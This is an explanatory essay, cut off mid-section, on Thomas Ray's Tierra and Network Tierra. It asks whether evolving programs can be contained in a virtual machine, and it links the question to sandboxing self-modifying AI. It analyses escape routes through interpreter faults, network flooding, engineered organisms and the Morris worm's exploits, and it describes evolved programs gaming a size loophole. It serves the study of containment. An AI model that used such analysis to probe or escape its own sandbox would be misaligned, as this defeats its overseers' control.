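# Can evolving programs be kept inside a virtual machine? Containment from Network Tierra to today's open-ended AI

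## What were Tierra and Network Tierra?

Tierra was a computer program that the ecologist Thomas Ray, then at the University of Delaware, wrote in late 1989 so that he could watch evolution happen in hours. It simulated a small computer that nobody had built, whose memory held short programs that did nothing except copy themselves. Copying occasionally introduced errors, and variants that copied themselves faster or lasted longer left more descendants, so natural selection acted on them roughly as it acts on bacteria in a flask. Programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for processor time and memory are called digital organisms.

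In 1995 Ray proposed Network Tierra, which would run Tierra over the internet on thousands of volunteers' machines. Its programs would copy themselves and evolve, much like a virus that rewrites itself, but Ray maintained that they could not escape because their code ran only on a simulated machine. Whether he was right matters in practice again, because researchers now run AI systems that rewrite their own code. Some of the enclosures around those systems are also called virtual machines, though they differ greatly from Tierra's.

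### Inside the soup

In most evolutionary software of the period, the programmer defined what counted as a good solution, and the software scored each candidate and bred from the best. Ray, in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, left out the scoring rule. He wanted open-ended evolution, which keeps producing structures its designer did not plan, and he thought a fixed score would limit what could appear. In Tierra, programs that copied themselves persisted and the rest disappeared.

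The programs occupied a block of memory that Ray named the soup. Tierra took this block from the host, the real computer and operating system that ran the simulation. The soup usually had room for about 60,000 instructions. Each program, or digital organism, owned one stretch of the soup and could claim a second in which to build a daughter. Only the owner could write to its stretch, but other programs could read and execute the code there. Ray compared this arrangement to a semi-permeable cell membrane.

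Programs in Tierra competed for processor time much as plants in a forest compete for sunlight. Each program, or digital organism, had its own simulated processor, with a few registers (slots that hold one number each) and a pointer to the next instruction. The host had only one real processor, so Tierra cycled through the population, running a small slice of instructions from each program in turn. When all slices were the same size, selection favoured short programs because they needed fewer turns to copy themselves. Making each slice proportional to the program's length removed that advantage.

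Self-copying programs soon fill a fixed space, so when the soup was about 80 percent full, a routine that Ray called the reaper began to remove programs from the head of a queue. New programs joined at the back and moved towards the head as they aged. Errors in execution moved a program up the queue, so faulty programs were removed sooner. A removed program lost its processor and its claim to memory, but its code stayed where it was until another program overwrote it.

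Tierra introduced variation in three ways. It flipped random bits anywhere in the soup, about one for every 10,000 instructions executed. It flipped bits more often during copying, about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. It also occasionally made small errors when executing instructions, so an instruction to add one might add two or nothing.

Mutations like these destroy ordinary software. Before he started, Ray consulted researchers at Los Alamos, who warned him that machine code was too brittle and that mutations would halt the system. Ray responded with two changes to the machine language. He cut it to 32 instructions, none with a number attached, so that five bits could encode any of them. Every five-bit pattern was therefore a valid instruction, and flipping a bit always turned one valid instruction into another. Charrel (1995), in *Tierra Network Version*, a report on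 her work programming for Ray, compared this with a typical processor of the day, whose 32-bit instruction words allow more than four billion patterns.

His other change was addressing by template. In most machine languages a jump names a numeric address, so it goes wrong if the code at that address moves. A jump in Tierra was instead followed by a short pattern of two instructions that do nothing, nop_0 and nop_1, and the simulated machine searched outward for the nearest complementary pattern. A jump followed by 0 0 0 1 continued at the nearest 1 1 1 0. If the search found no match within a set distance, the machine recorded an error and ignored the jump. Ray took the idea from molecules in a cell, which interact when their shapes fit, without using coordinates. Many mutations still did damage, but code could move around in memory and keep working.

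### The first run

Ray wrote one digital organism by hand, mainly to test the simulator. This ancestor was 80 instructions long, including 48 do-nothing instructions that formed its templates. To reproduce, it searched for the templates that marked its beginning and end, and subtracted one address from the other to get its length. It allocated a block of memory of that length for a daughter, then called its copying procedure, which copied the code one instruction at a time. A "divide" instruction then started the daughter running as a separate program. The first copy took 839 executed instructions and each later copy took 813.

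According to *Artificial life* (Levy, 1992), a journalist's account of the field, Ray first ran the system on the night of 3 January 1990, on a laptop in his bedroom. He expected to wait years before anything evolved. But the ancestor's descendants filled the soup, the reaper began removing programs, and a variant of 79 instructions began to displace the original. Then a program of only 45 instructions became common, although Ray had thought a program needed something over sixty to copy itself.

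Ray traced how one flipped bit can produce a parasite, a program that copies itself by executing a neighbour's code. The ancestor's copying procedure starts with the template 1 1 0 0, and the ancestor's end is marked by the template 1 1 1 0. If one bit flips in instruction 42, the third element of the first template, that template also becomes 1 1 1 0. A program with this mutation searches for its end, finds the false marker halfway along, and calculates its length as 45 instructions. Its daughter receives only those 45 instructions, so it lacks the copying procedure but still contains the call to it. When the daughter searches for 1 1 0 0, it finds no match in its own code and continues into neighbouring memory. If a complete program lies within a few hundred instructions, the daughter finds the template there and uses that program's copying code to copy itself. The memory rules permitted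 every step because they stopped programs from overwriting one another's code but not from executing it.

Parasites copied themselves quickly, but they depended on complete programs nearby. When those became scarce, the parasites' calls failed, the errors moved them up the reaper's queue, and the complete programs recovered. Ray saw the two populations rise and fall in cycles like those of predators and prey. Some programs of 79 instructions were resistant to the parasite, and a parasite of 51 instructions got around the resistance. Later programs took over a visiting parasite's processor and used it to copy themselves. Levy writes that the system reached an arms race within ten minutes, but that can only have been the start of the sequence. The whole sequence took about a billion instructions by Ray's count, which would take three and a half days at the laptop's speed of 12 million an hour.

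One later result bears more directly on containment. Ray let a run continue for fifteen billion instructions, allotting processor time in proportion to the memory each program claimed. At the end he examined one surviving program. Its code was 36 instructions long, but it claimed space for 72 and so received twice the processor time. The program had evolved to exploit a loophole in how Tierra measured size, which nobody had planned for, but it never left the soup or broke any rule of the simulated machine.

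### Why Ray wanted a network

Despite this ecology, the programs stayed small. Where selection favoured short code, the best copier Ray found had 22 instructions and executed 146 instructions to copy itself, compared with the ancestor's 839. It was more efficient than the ancestor, but simpler. In *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, Ray (1995) explained that on a single machine, a longer, more complex program takes longer to copy and so loses to a simple, fast one. By then he was working at ATR, a research laboratory near Kyoto.

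Ray wanted to create a digital counterpart of the Cambrian explosion. For roughly three billion years, life on Earth had consisted mostly of single cells. Then, about 540 million years ago by current dating (Ray wrote 600 million), most of the major groups of animals appeared within a geologically short time. Ray hoped to bring digital organisms to a similar threshold, with "multi-celled" programs made of several processes that run in parallel and do different jobs.

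He had two reasons to think a large, changing network would help, one of which came from field biology. Complex organisms evolve among other evolving species, and such communities need a lot of room, preferably in partly isolated habitats where conditions differ and change. He thought the internet offered such an environment.

The other reason was the selection pressures a network would create. Tierra was to run on each volunteer's machine at low priority, using only the processor time its owner left over, which might be plentiful at night and almost nil during office hours. A program that could detect these differences and send its offspring to the better machines would have an advantage over one that copied itself blindly. Ray imagined digital organisms migrating around the planet each day to stay on its dark side. Organisms on the same machine would have to share its processor time, so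 he also expected selection for some way of spreading out. After that, he thought, the organisms would mostly be adapting to each other. He compared this to a rain forest on white sand, where hundreds of thousands of species have adapted to one another and hardly any of the richness comes from the sand.

I̶t is a good argument for why complexity might pay, but it does not show that it would.

Sensing takes extra instructions, all of which have to be copied, so the longer program wins only if what it learns about other machines outweighs the burden of the extra copying. Ray called it an open question whether evolution could reach such complexity in computers at all, and the runs that followed tested this trade-off.

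Ray also planned to get useful software from evolution. He did not want to steer it towards particular applications, since someone who had only ever seen algae could not have set out to breed corn. Instead, people would watch the wild programs, pick out promising ones and domesticate them, as farmers did with plants and animals.

### How the network version worked

Ray, in *Network Tierra FAQ*, compared the design to the World Wide Web, which exists because many people run web servers. Volunteers would download and install a Tierra server, and each computer running one would become a node. The server was an ordinary C program. Only the digital organisms, not the server, copied themselves, mutated and moved between machines, and they moved only between Tierra servers. Ray (1998), in *Network Tierra*, described the nodes as an archipelago whose food supply kept changing. When a machine's owner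 touched the keyboard or mouse, Tierra slept on that machine for ten minutes.

Migration happened at birth. A program built its daughter in the local soup as before, but could then have the server send the daughter's code to another node, where the server placed it in its own soup. Charrel describes four types of message between servers in the first version: one carried a daughter's code, two carried requests for information and the replies, and one passed on the addresses of other nodes. She and her colleagues chose a fast transmission method that does not guarantee delivery. They accepted that some offspring would be lost because real networks are unreliable and Tierra was designed to be an unreliable computer.

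The TPing instruction gave a program information for choosing where to send its offspring. It was named after "ping", the Unix command that checks whether another computer responds. According to Ray (1998), TPing returned a small record about another node, which included the number of simulated instructions the node was executing per second, the number of digital organisms living there, the size of its soup and the round-trip time for a message. The network version needed more instructions than the original, so Ray enlarged the set from 32 to 64.

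Ray (1998), in *The Network Ancestor*, shows how a program could use these records. The ancestor he wrote for the network took up 960 bytes, of which 320 were heritable code. It split early into two kinds of process. One kind copied the code, while the other, eventually eight processes working in parallel, collected TPing records from eight nodes and compared them in pairs, keeping the better of each pair until one was left. The better record was the one with the higher node speed divided by number of inhabitants. If one node runs 20,000 instructions a second for 100 organisms and another runs 10,000 for 20, each inhabitant gets 200 instructions a second on the first and 500 on the second, so the daughter goes to the second node, although it is slower.

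### Three things that people call a sandbox

A sandbox is any arrangement meant to limit what the code inside it can affect. An escape occurs when that code affects the host or the network in a way the sandbox was meant to prevent. Tierra's sandbox was an interpreter virtual machine, a program that simulates a computer with its own instruction set. Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger that a virtual computer is one "that could exist but doesn't". Most engineers today use "virtual machine" to mean a hardware virtual machine, a simulated copy of a real computer that runs an ordinary operating system. A container, by contrast, is a group of ordinary processes to which the host's operating system gives a restricted view of the machine.

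A two-step program brings out the differences. It makes the number 4, then saves that number in a file.

In Tierra's original language, the first step takes four instructions: set a register to zero, flip its lowest bit, and shift it left twice. The 1990 ancestor contains this sequence because it needs the length of its templates. The soup stores the four instructions as the bytes 04, 02, 03 and 03. Tierra reads the first byte, looks it up in a table and runs a C function that sets a number in Tierra's own records to zero. It then looks up the next byte and runs the matching function. The host's processor executes these functions, never the four bytes. If an Intel-type processor did execute the bytes, it would instead add 2 to a register and then add a number from memory. The second step is impossible because none of the 32 instructions can open a file. In the software's manual, Ray lists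 the lack of any input or output among the original design's faults.

Containment then depends on the interpreter. Tierra has an instruction that copies code to an address held in a register, and the C function that implements it must check that the organism is allowed to write to that address. If that check were missing or wrong, the function could overwrite Tierra's own data, even though the organism had run no instructions on the real processor. Each instruction added to the language, including those for migration and TPing, adds more code that must be correct. The manual describes Tierra as research-grade software that "may not be completely bug free".

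In a hardware virtual machine, the program consists of native code, instructions that the host's processor executes directly. The processor makes the number 4 itself, at full speed. To save the file, the program calls the operating system inside the virtual machine, which tries to write to a simulated disk. Control then passes to the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine, which records the change in a file on the host. A fault in the inner operating system may give the program control of everything inside the virtual machine, but that alone does not let it escape. Containment depends on the hypervisor, the code that simulates disks and network cards, and the processor features that separate the virtual machine's memory from the host's.

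A container also runs native code, and the first step is the same. The second step happens directly in the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, with no second operating system in between. The kernel checks what this group of processes may see and then writes the file. A fault in any part of the kernel that the program can reach may therefore let the program escape. A setting that exposes the wrong directory or grants too many privileges may also let it escape, even if the software has no faults.

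People accept native code in large part because it is fast. Ray estimated that Tierra's imaginary processor would run about a hundred times faster if it were built in silicon. In his 1995 plan, he also suggested that once people had domesticated a digital organism and removed its ability to reproduce, they might translate it into native code that ran directly on the host.

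## Why did Ray say that the programs could not escape?

In late 1989, before he settled on a simulated machine for Tierra, Ray meant to let native code evolve directly in the memory of a personal computer, where mutating programs would compete for space. He had been following the news about computer viruses and wondered whether such programs could count as living. He also knew that his evolving programs might escape. According to Levy, Ray intended to use a PC with no connection to other computers, put metal bars over its disk drive and serial port, and label it "containment facility".

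The bars made accidents less likely, but a careless or malicious person could still have copied a program off the machine. Levy imagines such a program reaching a large shared computer on the Delaware campus, infecting other people's jobs there and moving on to the international networks. That route is doubtful, because native code runs only on the kind of processor it was made for, and a campus mainframe would seldom have had the same kind as a PC. But millions of other PCs did have the same kind. In *Viruses Are Good for You*, a magazine article on people who bred self-copying programs, Dibbell (1995) pointed out that Ray's plan might have produced viruses well suited to every computer with the same instruction set.

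Worries about escape had a recent precedent in the worm that Robert Morris, a student at Cornell University, released in November 1988. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without attaching itself to other software. Morris's reached several thousand computers and slowed many of them to a standstill. Its copies all worked in much the same way, so once programmers had taken one apart they knew how to stop the rest. Levy worried that Ray's programs would keep changing. Each attempt to remove them would leave behind the variants that were hardest to remove, as spraying with DDT left the insects that could survive it.

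Ray visited Los Alamos about a year after the worm, where the artificial-life researchers Chris Langton and Doyne Farmer suggested a different design. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that one general-purpose machine can imitate any other. Ray could therefore invent a computer, simulate it inside a real one and let his programs evolve in the invented machine's language. Unlike the metal bars, this design would still offer protection if somebody carried a program off on a disk. The program would not work, because no other computer used that language.

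### How dangerous was the first plan?

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), Ray gave three reasons for avoiding real machine code. The most urgent was that evolution might turn it into viruses or worms that people could not eradicate, because their code would keep changing. He also did not want to tie the experiment to one model of processor, which would soon be obsolete. And he doubted that real machine languages could support much evolution, since almost any random change to a working program breaks it. He noted that this doubt might make the other reasons moot, because machine code that cannot evolve could not become a pest.

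An ordinary computer does not flip bits in the programs it runs, and its operating system does not kill old programs to make room for new ones, so an experimenter would have to modify the machine before evolution could start. In *The Virtual Machine*, Ray (1996) later accepted that programs evolved on a modified machine might spread to unmodified ones of the same type, but he thought it unlikely that they would go on evolving there, or even reproducing. If he was right, the fear of an endlessly changing pest was exaggerated, though a program can do harm without evolving, as Morris's worm did.

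Mark Ludwig, a physicist in Arizona who had left academic research, took the course that Ray had given up and studied evolution in real computer viruses. According to Dibbell, Ludwig reasoned that anyone who designs a world for digital organisms can adjust its rules until something lifelike appears. Nobody had designed DOS, the operating system of most PCs, for self-copying programs, so he considered viruses the only artificial life whose surroundings had not been arranged to suit it. The criticism has some force against Tierra, since Ray built its language to tolerate mutation. However, viruses also involve design, since people write them.

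In 1991 Ray had written that viruses and worms could copy themselves but, fortunately, could not evolve. Ludwig then wrote software that let a virus pass on variations in its disguise, so if antivirus programs missed one variant, they could also miss its descendants. He reported tests in which such viruses evaded the scanners of the day. The evolution was narrow, since only the disguise varied, but it took place on ordinary PCs. The viruses carried their own source of variation and needed no modified machine, which weakens Ray's later reassurance.

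Ludwig could not have used Ray's form of containment. A virus written in an invented language would have been safe, but he would have learned nothing from it about life in an environment nobody had prepared.

### The argument of 1995

Ray's claim about Tierra changed little over the years. In 1991 he wrote that its programs would be nothing more than data on a real computer. *Digital Darwinism* (1992), in the University of Delaware's magazine *Messenger*, similarly told the public that outside the simulator the creatures were no riskier than a word processor's text file. In *Digital Evolution as a Complex System* (1994), Ray wrote that they "can not escape because they run exclusively on a virtual computer". By 1996 he was writing of "absolute security". Over the same years, Tierra went from running on a single machine to exchanging messages with copies of itself on other machines.

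Ray needed other people to accept the claim, because Network Tierra depended on volunteers. He told Dibbell that explaining why the programs could not escape "quiets the nervous people", though some still looked nervous. Danny Hillis, who had founded the supercomputer company Thinking Machines, expected a different problem, that administrators might refuse to give even spare processor time to a program that did nothing for them.

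Ray set out the argument most fully in his 1995 proposal, and he added the rule about addresses in his answers to frequent questions. It has five premises:

1. A digital organism's code means nothing on any real machine. Only Tierra interprets it, and everywhere else it is data.
2. The program that interprets the code does not evolve. Mutation affects the organisms, never the Tierra server.
3. All traffic between nodes passes through that program. An organism executes an instruction, and the server sends the message.
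4. The messages are harmless data as they cross the internet.
5. Organisms can send messages only to participating nodes, because the server replaces whatever address they suggest with one from its own list.

Ray concluded that the organisms could neither reach the real machines and the real network nor detect that they existed.

Ray's claim about detection does not fit the rest of his plan. He wanted organisms to evolve senses for conditions on the network, and the TPing instruction gave them real measurements of other nodes. Charrel also lists the type of the underlying operating system in the TPing record. An organism could therefore respond to facts about the host, although it received them only as numbers that Tierra supplied. This kind of detection is not an escape, but it means that the barrier let information in by design. The question is how well it kept the programs from getting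 out.

### How the server chose an address

Ray compared the address rule to the way an operating system protects memory. An ordinary program requests memory from the operating system and receives an indirect handle to a segment, rather than picking a physical location itself. An organism in Network Tierra likewise supplied a network address only as a suggestion, which the server converted to the closest address on its list, meaning the one that differed in the fewest bits.

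Suppose that addresses have four bits and an organism supplies 1011 as the destination for a message. The server's list holds 0011, 1100 and 0100, which differ from 1011 in one, three and four bits respectively. The server therefore sends the message to 0011, the closest match, and the organism cannot make it use 1011 instead.

Internet addresses had 32 bits, so a program could suggest about 4.3 billion of them, and each one led to some machine on the list. Ray had designed the instruction set in a similar way, making every five-bit pattern a valid instruction. This method suits evolving code well, because mutants produce many odd values and a filter that rejected bad addresses might have let one through. His system treated no address as bad, so a mutant could not find an exception by trying unusual numbers.

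The rule was only as reliable as the list, though, and the list could grow. A node loaded its known addresses from a file at start-up. In the version that Charrel helped to write, the server also added the address of any unknown machine that sent it a message. New volunteers could therefore join without anyone editing files, but the list might also come to include any machine that sent a message Tierra could decode. One type of message announced an address, and the server took the address from the message itself, so a dishonest sender could in principle have announced a machine whose owner had never heard of Tierra. That machine would have received unwanted packets, but they could not have infected it because nothing on it would have interpreted them.

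Charrel also warns that the server assumed every line of the address file was correctly formed, so a mistake in a line added by hand would crash Tierra the next time it started. The server also wrote names and addresses from the network into this file. Such a crash would not be an escape, but it shows that the rule existed as C code that contained its programmers' assumptions.

### Could the code run anywhere else?

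The strongest part of Ray's argument is that Tierran code means nothing on a real machine. This was true in 1995, and it addressed the accident that had worried Langton and Farmer, because copying the whole soup to other computers would not have started any of the organisms.

If something directed a real processor to the bytes of a Tierran program, it would execute them as unrelated operations, and the process would most probably crash. Ray's point about brittle machine languages supports his claim, because an arbitrary string of native instructions is extremely unlikely to be a working program, let alone one that copies itself.

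Ray's claim also depends on which interpreters people have installed. He wrote that an organism was no more likely to work on a real computer than a Macintosh program was to run on an IBM PC. But a Macintosh could already run PC software using programs that simulated a PC, and Ray himself mentioned these programs in 1996 to explain what a virtual computer was. Ray could simulate an invented machine because of Turing's result, and the same result means that anyone else can simulate it too. Tierra's source code was free to download, so anyone who wanted to run the organisms without Ray's restrictions could have altered a copy.

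An organism could not install Tierra on a new machine, so its code could become active only where a person had provided an interpreter. If the project had succeeded, many more computers would have had one. Dibbell looked forward to interpreters running on nearly all the world's networked computers, which would then act as one enormous machine. Ray's claim would still be true of a computer without Tierra, but few computers would be without it, and the safety of those running it would depend on the interpreter alone.

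### What the interpreter has to get right

The remaining premises describe how the Tierra server was supposed to behave, so they may be false if the C program did not do what its designers intended.

The claim that the server does not evolve assumes some of the containment it is meant to support. Mutations changed the contents of the soup, and the compiled server lay outside it, so the server could not change from one generation to the next. But while the server ran, only its own memory checks kept the organisms from reaching it. Ray's comparison with protected memory has the same weakness. On many computers the processor itself blocks a program from accessing memory it does not own, whereas in Tierra only the server's C code did this.

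A program that never changes can still have faults, and they remain until a person finds and removes them. Meanwhile, the organisms keep trying new sequences of instructions. A thousand nodes, each executing 10,000 Tierran instructions a second, would execute about 860 billion in a day. Nearly all would repeat what earlier organisms had done, but some would combine instructions and register values in ways that no programmer had thought to test. Software engineers feed random input to programs because untested combinations like these can expose faults.

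The server also changed, because people revised it. Ray expected that experience would "certainly lead to redesign", after which volunteers would have to install the program again. Each revision could remove old faults and introduce new ones.

The claim that all traffic passes through the server has a different gap. Sending everything through one program makes it possible to limit and inspect the traffic, but none of the five premises sets a limit. A flood of correctly formed messages between participating nodes would satisfy all five and could still clog the network. That would count as an escape in the sense used here, because the enclosure was meant to prevent such effects on the real network. Ray foresaw the problem and promised hard limits on each organism's communication, to keep mutants from "spewing to the net", and said that his group would watch the total. If the load was still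 too high, he would make sending messages use up an organism's processor time. Organisms that sent fewer would then have more time left to copy themselves, so selection would favour them. These measures are sensible, but they are additions to the argument, and he could not deduce from it that they would be enough.

The programmers wanted anyone to be able to run Tierra on a standard Unix machine, so they required that it work without administrator privileges. As a result, code that somehow took control of the server would have had only the powers of the user who had started it, though it could still have deleted that user's files. Ray also had a working version for the Amiga and planned one for the Macintosh. Those computers' operating systems gave much less protection, so a program that wrote to the wrong place in memory could damage other programs or crash the whole machine.

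Ray's argument needs a sixth premise, that the server contains no fault that an organism's actions could trigger with effects outside the soup. With that premise and limits on traffic, his conclusion about reaching the real machines follows. Without it, he has shown that the design is sound, but the software that implements it could still contain such a fault. Ray did not rely on reasoning alone. He mentioned in his proposal that Sun Microsystems had hired a security specialist, Tsutomu Shimomura, to review the project.

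### Mail and spreadsheets

Ray made two poorly chosen comparisons with familiar software to make the argument easier to accept. He wrote that the mail program ran on every node of the internet and carried messages from humans, who were beyond anyone's control and sometimes malicious, but that the messages caused no trouble on the network because they were just data. He also thought an organism was no more likely to become active on a real machine than the numbers in a spreadsheet were to execute and copy themselves.

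Morris's worm had spread partly through sendmail, the program that handled mail on many Unix machines. Sendmail had a debugging option, and where an administrator had left it on, a remote sender could supply commands in place of a recipient's address and the machine would run them. The worm used this to start a copy of itself. A little over six years later, Ray gave the mail program as his example of a well-behaved program.

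The worm also used finger, a service that told outsiders who was logged in to a machine. The program behind it read each request into a fixed-size space without checking the request's length, so the worm sent one that was too long. The excess overwrote the program's record of where to continue, and on one type of computer the processor then ran part of the request as native code, although it had arrived as data.

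Ray's spreadsheet comparison remained accurate for about a year. In the summer of 1995, a few months after his proposal, a virus called Concept began to spread widely in Microsoft Word documents. Another, Laroux, did the same in Excel spreadsheets from July 1996. Both were macros, small programs stored in a document to automate work. When a user opened an infected file, the macro ran and copied itself to where it could enter other files. Ray repeated the comparison with a word processor's text file on a page dated 15 July 1996. He was literally correct that a plain text file could not execute, but by then the documents that many people exchanged at work could contain programs that ran when opened.

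Macro viruses are a close parallel to Tierra. A macro, like a Tierra organism, was data to the computer's processor, and Word or Excel interpreted it. Whether a file was harmful therefore depended on what the program that opened it would do with the contents, so calling the file data did not show that it was safe.

The macro viruses are weaker evidence against Tierra itself. They could spread without exploiting a fault because Microsoft had built its macro languages to copy macros between files and run them automatically. Tierra's language had no instruction for opening a file, and its network instructions could reach only addresses on the server's list. An organism therefore could not have done what Concept did by following the rules of its language.

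The finger service is the more troubling case. It was a small C program that did a simple job and received messages from strangers, and one missing check let a sender take over the machine. The Tierra server was a larger C program that also received messages from strangers. Charrel writes that she used a standard tool to generate the routines that decode messages, instead of writing each by hand. This probably helped, but the server then had to act on the decoded messages, and the people who wrote that part could make the same mistakes as other programmers.

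### The best reply for Ray

In Ray's defence, Morris knew how the finger program handled a long request, and he wrote the worm's attack for a particular processor. An organism in Tierra has no such knowledge, and selection favours only success at making copies inside Tierra. The first parasite needed only one flipped bit, which gave it an immediate reproductive advantage. Half of an attack on the server would bring no extra offspring, so an attack that needed dozens of exact bytes would have to appear all together, by chance.

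Rough arithmetic suggests that an organism's bytes are very unlikely to work as a self-copying program on a real computer. Suppose the shortest native program that can copy itself on a volunteer's computer takes 50 bytes. There are about 10^120 different strings of that length. Even on the generous assumption that a trillion trillion of them would work, the chance that an arbitrary string is one of them is about 1 in 10^96. Evolved code is not random, but selection shapes it for what it does in Tierra, which has no useful connection with what the same bytes would do on a real processor. A billion servers making a billion attempts a second would still have no realistic prospect of success. The organism would also need a fault that made the host execute its bytes.

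Crashes also partly support Ray's case. An organism that crashes the server on a single computer destroys its own population, so selection removes the tendency to cause crashes. A network weakens this protection, because the organism's relatives survive on other nodes and can send offspring to the crashed node when it restarts.

The reply is weaker for faults that help organisms reproduce within the soup, like the size loophole that organisms had evolved to exploit in the original Tierra. Selection could build up the use of such a fault gradually, because each improvement gave an advantage. It would have equally favoured organisms that exploited a fault in the network version to gain extra memory or overwrite their neighbours. Exploiting such a fault might have damaged something outside the soup, depending on how the C program happened to arrange its data. The reply also does not address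 people who design organisms by hand or send forged messages to a node, which was the kind of threat that concerned the project's own security reviewers.

Ray therefore had good reason to dismiss the fear he met most often, that his organisms would spread to unrelated computers and multiply there. But the phrase "absolute security" implied protection from other harm too. An ordinary programming mistake is enough to crash a server or overload a connection, and the first network tests with mutation switched on soon exposed several such mistakes.

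### Exporting organisms as native code

Ray expected companies to domesticate useful organisms by breeding them and perhaps adding handwritten code. The companies would then sell the results, possibly after translating them into native code for speed. By translating them, the companies would deliberately give up the first premise, the strongest part of the argument, because a real processor could run the translated programs.

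He replaced it with two other safeguards. The companies would neuter an organism before selling it, removing its ability to reproduce so that it could not spread. Customers would then run it in an environment without mutations, where it could not regain that ability.

It is hard to know whether the neutering has worked. Ray did not think buyers would need to check evolved code line by line. Someone who raises a puppy as a guard dog, he wrote, cannot inspect its neural circuitry but can see whether it barks at strangers and is friendly to the family. Watching a product's behaviour is a reasonable way to judge whether it does its job, but can miss an ability that appears only in circumstances nobody tried. Tierra's 45-instruction parasite had no copying procedure of its own, so an inspector who looked for one would have passed it as sterile, yet it reproduced by using the code of neighbouring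 organisms. A customer's computer would have no such neighbours, but its operating system would have functions for copying files, which a neutered program might use instead.

What a translated program could reach would depend largely on the translator. If the translator turned each Tierran instruction into native instructions that did only the same thing, and kept every check on memory, the translated program could reach no more than the original. But checks take time, and speed was the reason for translating. A product also has to affect something outside itself to be worth buying, so somebody would have to give it access that the organisms in the soup never had, to files, messages or other programs.

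Ray thought the most obvious products would be autonomous network agents, programs that travel between computers on a user's behalf, because the organisms would have evolved to find their way around a network. General Magic, which was developing such agents in the mid-1990s, kept them inside interpreters, much as Ray kept his organisms. Dibbell reports that the company still added cryptographic restrictions to stop an agent from taking control of the host. An agent descended from Ray's organisms and translated into native code would have run without the interpreter, and its makers would have had to add their own restrictions.

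## What security problems did the project's own reviewers see?

Sun Microsystems hired Tsutomu Shimomura, a security specialist at the San Diego Supercomputer Center, to review Network Tierra. He became famous in February 1995 for helping to catch the fugitive hacker Kevin Mitnick. That year he discussed the project with Ray and nine other people at the first Tierra workshop, at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico. Most of the others were programmers who were adapting Tierra to different kinds of computer. Charles Ofria and Titus Brown, from Caltech, worked on Avida, a separate system for evolving self-copying programs. Only Shimomura and Julia Menapace, who came with him, listed security among their subjects.

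The Santa Fe Institute paid for most of the participants, while Sun paid for Shimomura and for its own employee Jan Hauser. Sun had also promised Ray help with network programming, so it was backing the project that Shimomura was reviewing.

*1995 Tierra Workshop Report* (Ray, 1995) is the only known account of the discussion. Eight participants commented on Ray's draft, but Shimomura and Menapace did not. Shimomura's analysis therefore survives only in Ray's version, though Ray recorded points on which he and Shimomura disagreed.

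### Policy, design and behaviour

Shimomura began with general advice. A project should first set a security policy, which defines what it wants to allow and forbid. Its design and code then express what the builders think the system does. To find out what it really does, they need tests, because it can be very hard to prove that a program behaves as intended.

Tierra's address rule shows how a policy, its design and the software can differ. Under the policy, organisms should send messages only to participating nodes, and Ray designed the address matching to ensure this. But the software also let unknown machines onto the server's list. A reviewer who read only Ray's description of the matching would have missed this gap.

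Ray's case for containment was almost entirely about design. Shimomura named two problems that he thought were specific to Tierra. Both were about policy and could arise even if the code had no faults. He also mentioned many problems that Tierra shared with other network software.

### Planting bananas in the rain forest

Tierra's simulated machine could carry out any computation, so a large network of nodes would form a general-purpose computer, perhaps the largest in the world. Shimomura expected this to attract people who wanted the processor time for their own work. An intruder could design an organism that competed well while also doing part of that work, then release it into the network. The organism would multiply and might evolve to do the work better.

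This would defeat the purpose of the reserve. The workshop compared it to cutting down the rain forest to plant bananas, or to plant cocaine if the work was something like code-breaking, which many volunteers would not want to support. Code-breaking was a reasonable example because in 1994 about 600 volunteers had used spare time on some 1,600 computers to factor a 129-digit number and so read a message that had been a public challenge since 1977.

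Tierra would have been a poor machine for breaking codes, though. In 1996, one of Ray's nodes executed about 10,000 Tierran instructions a second when it was running well. Ten thousand such nodes would have executed 100 million a second, roughly what one good workstation of the time could do in native code. Anyone serious about breaking codes would have done better to borrow a few workstations, but several people at the workshop thought somebody might try it on Tierra anyway, for fun.

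Ray objected that domesticated organisms do not survive in the wild. Bananas, for example, die when planted in a rain forest. An engineered organism would carry the extra burden of the computation, so selection would eliminate either the organism or the computation.

A simple calculation supports him. Suppose the burden leaves the engineered organisms with 10 percent fewer offspring per generation than their wild competitors. If the two kinds start equal in number, the engineered kind falls to about one in a thousand after 66 generations. Ray's nodes went through several hundred generations a day in a June 1996 test, so this decline would have taken a few hours.

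However, the burden might be much smaller than that. Each process in a network organism received its own processor time, so a computation could run alongside the copying without slowing it down. Wild rivals, though, might use their extra processes to copy faster. If the computation made no difference to reproduction, selection would not remove it or repair errors in it. At the copying-error rates of the original Tierra, half of the lineages carrying a 100-instruction computation would have an error in it after roughly 7 to 17 generations.

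The dispute was over how long an engineered organism would keep working. Ray was probably right that it would degenerate. But for the participants who disagreed with him, including Shimomura, to be right, a talented programmer only had to keep one working until the job was done. The workshop did not settle the matter.

### Flooding from false nodes

Ray then proposed a method that did not depend on the organism's ability to compete. An intruder could set up one or more false nodes to flood the network with engineered organisms, and the nodes would keep replacing them as selection removed them. Everyone at the workshop agreed that this could work.

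In a simple model from population genetics, if a fraction m of each generation arrives from outside, and the arriving kind leaves a fraction s fewer offspring than the residents, its share of the population settles at m/s. With the 10 percent disadvantage used above, if false nodes supplied 5 percent of each generation, engineered programs would make up half the population. At 10 percent, they would take over completely. The model ignores mutation, but it would matter less here because undamaged copies would keep arriving.

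The participants still thought that an intruder would find the attack very difficult and might never get a useful answer out of it. They suggested writing monitoring tools that could recognise a flood. They thought a single engineered organism released quietly would be much harder to detect, and probably impossible, presumably because the reserve existed to produce unfamiliar code. Their only suggestion for detecting one was to look for the traffic an intruder would need to collect results from so many machines.

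Domesticating the organisms, as Ray planned, would have made engineered ones easier to build. Anyone who learned to insert handwritten code into captured organisms could have used the same skills to put altered ones back.

In both kinds of intrusion, the organisms would have used only the processor time that volunteers had given, so neither would have been an escape. Ray's argument about virtual machines therefore did not address them. An organism can stay in the soup and still do work that the computer's owner would refuse to host.

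### Askenazi's bulldozers

Manor Askenazi, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, then tried to take over the reserve. *Who*, the participants' list for the second workshop, lists his subjects as "Parallel Platforms, Subversion". Ray (1996) explained in *Manor Askenazi's efforts to subvert Tierra* that Askenazi had no interest in flooding and preferred Shimomura's idea of a handmade organism that could win on its own, which he considered more elegant.

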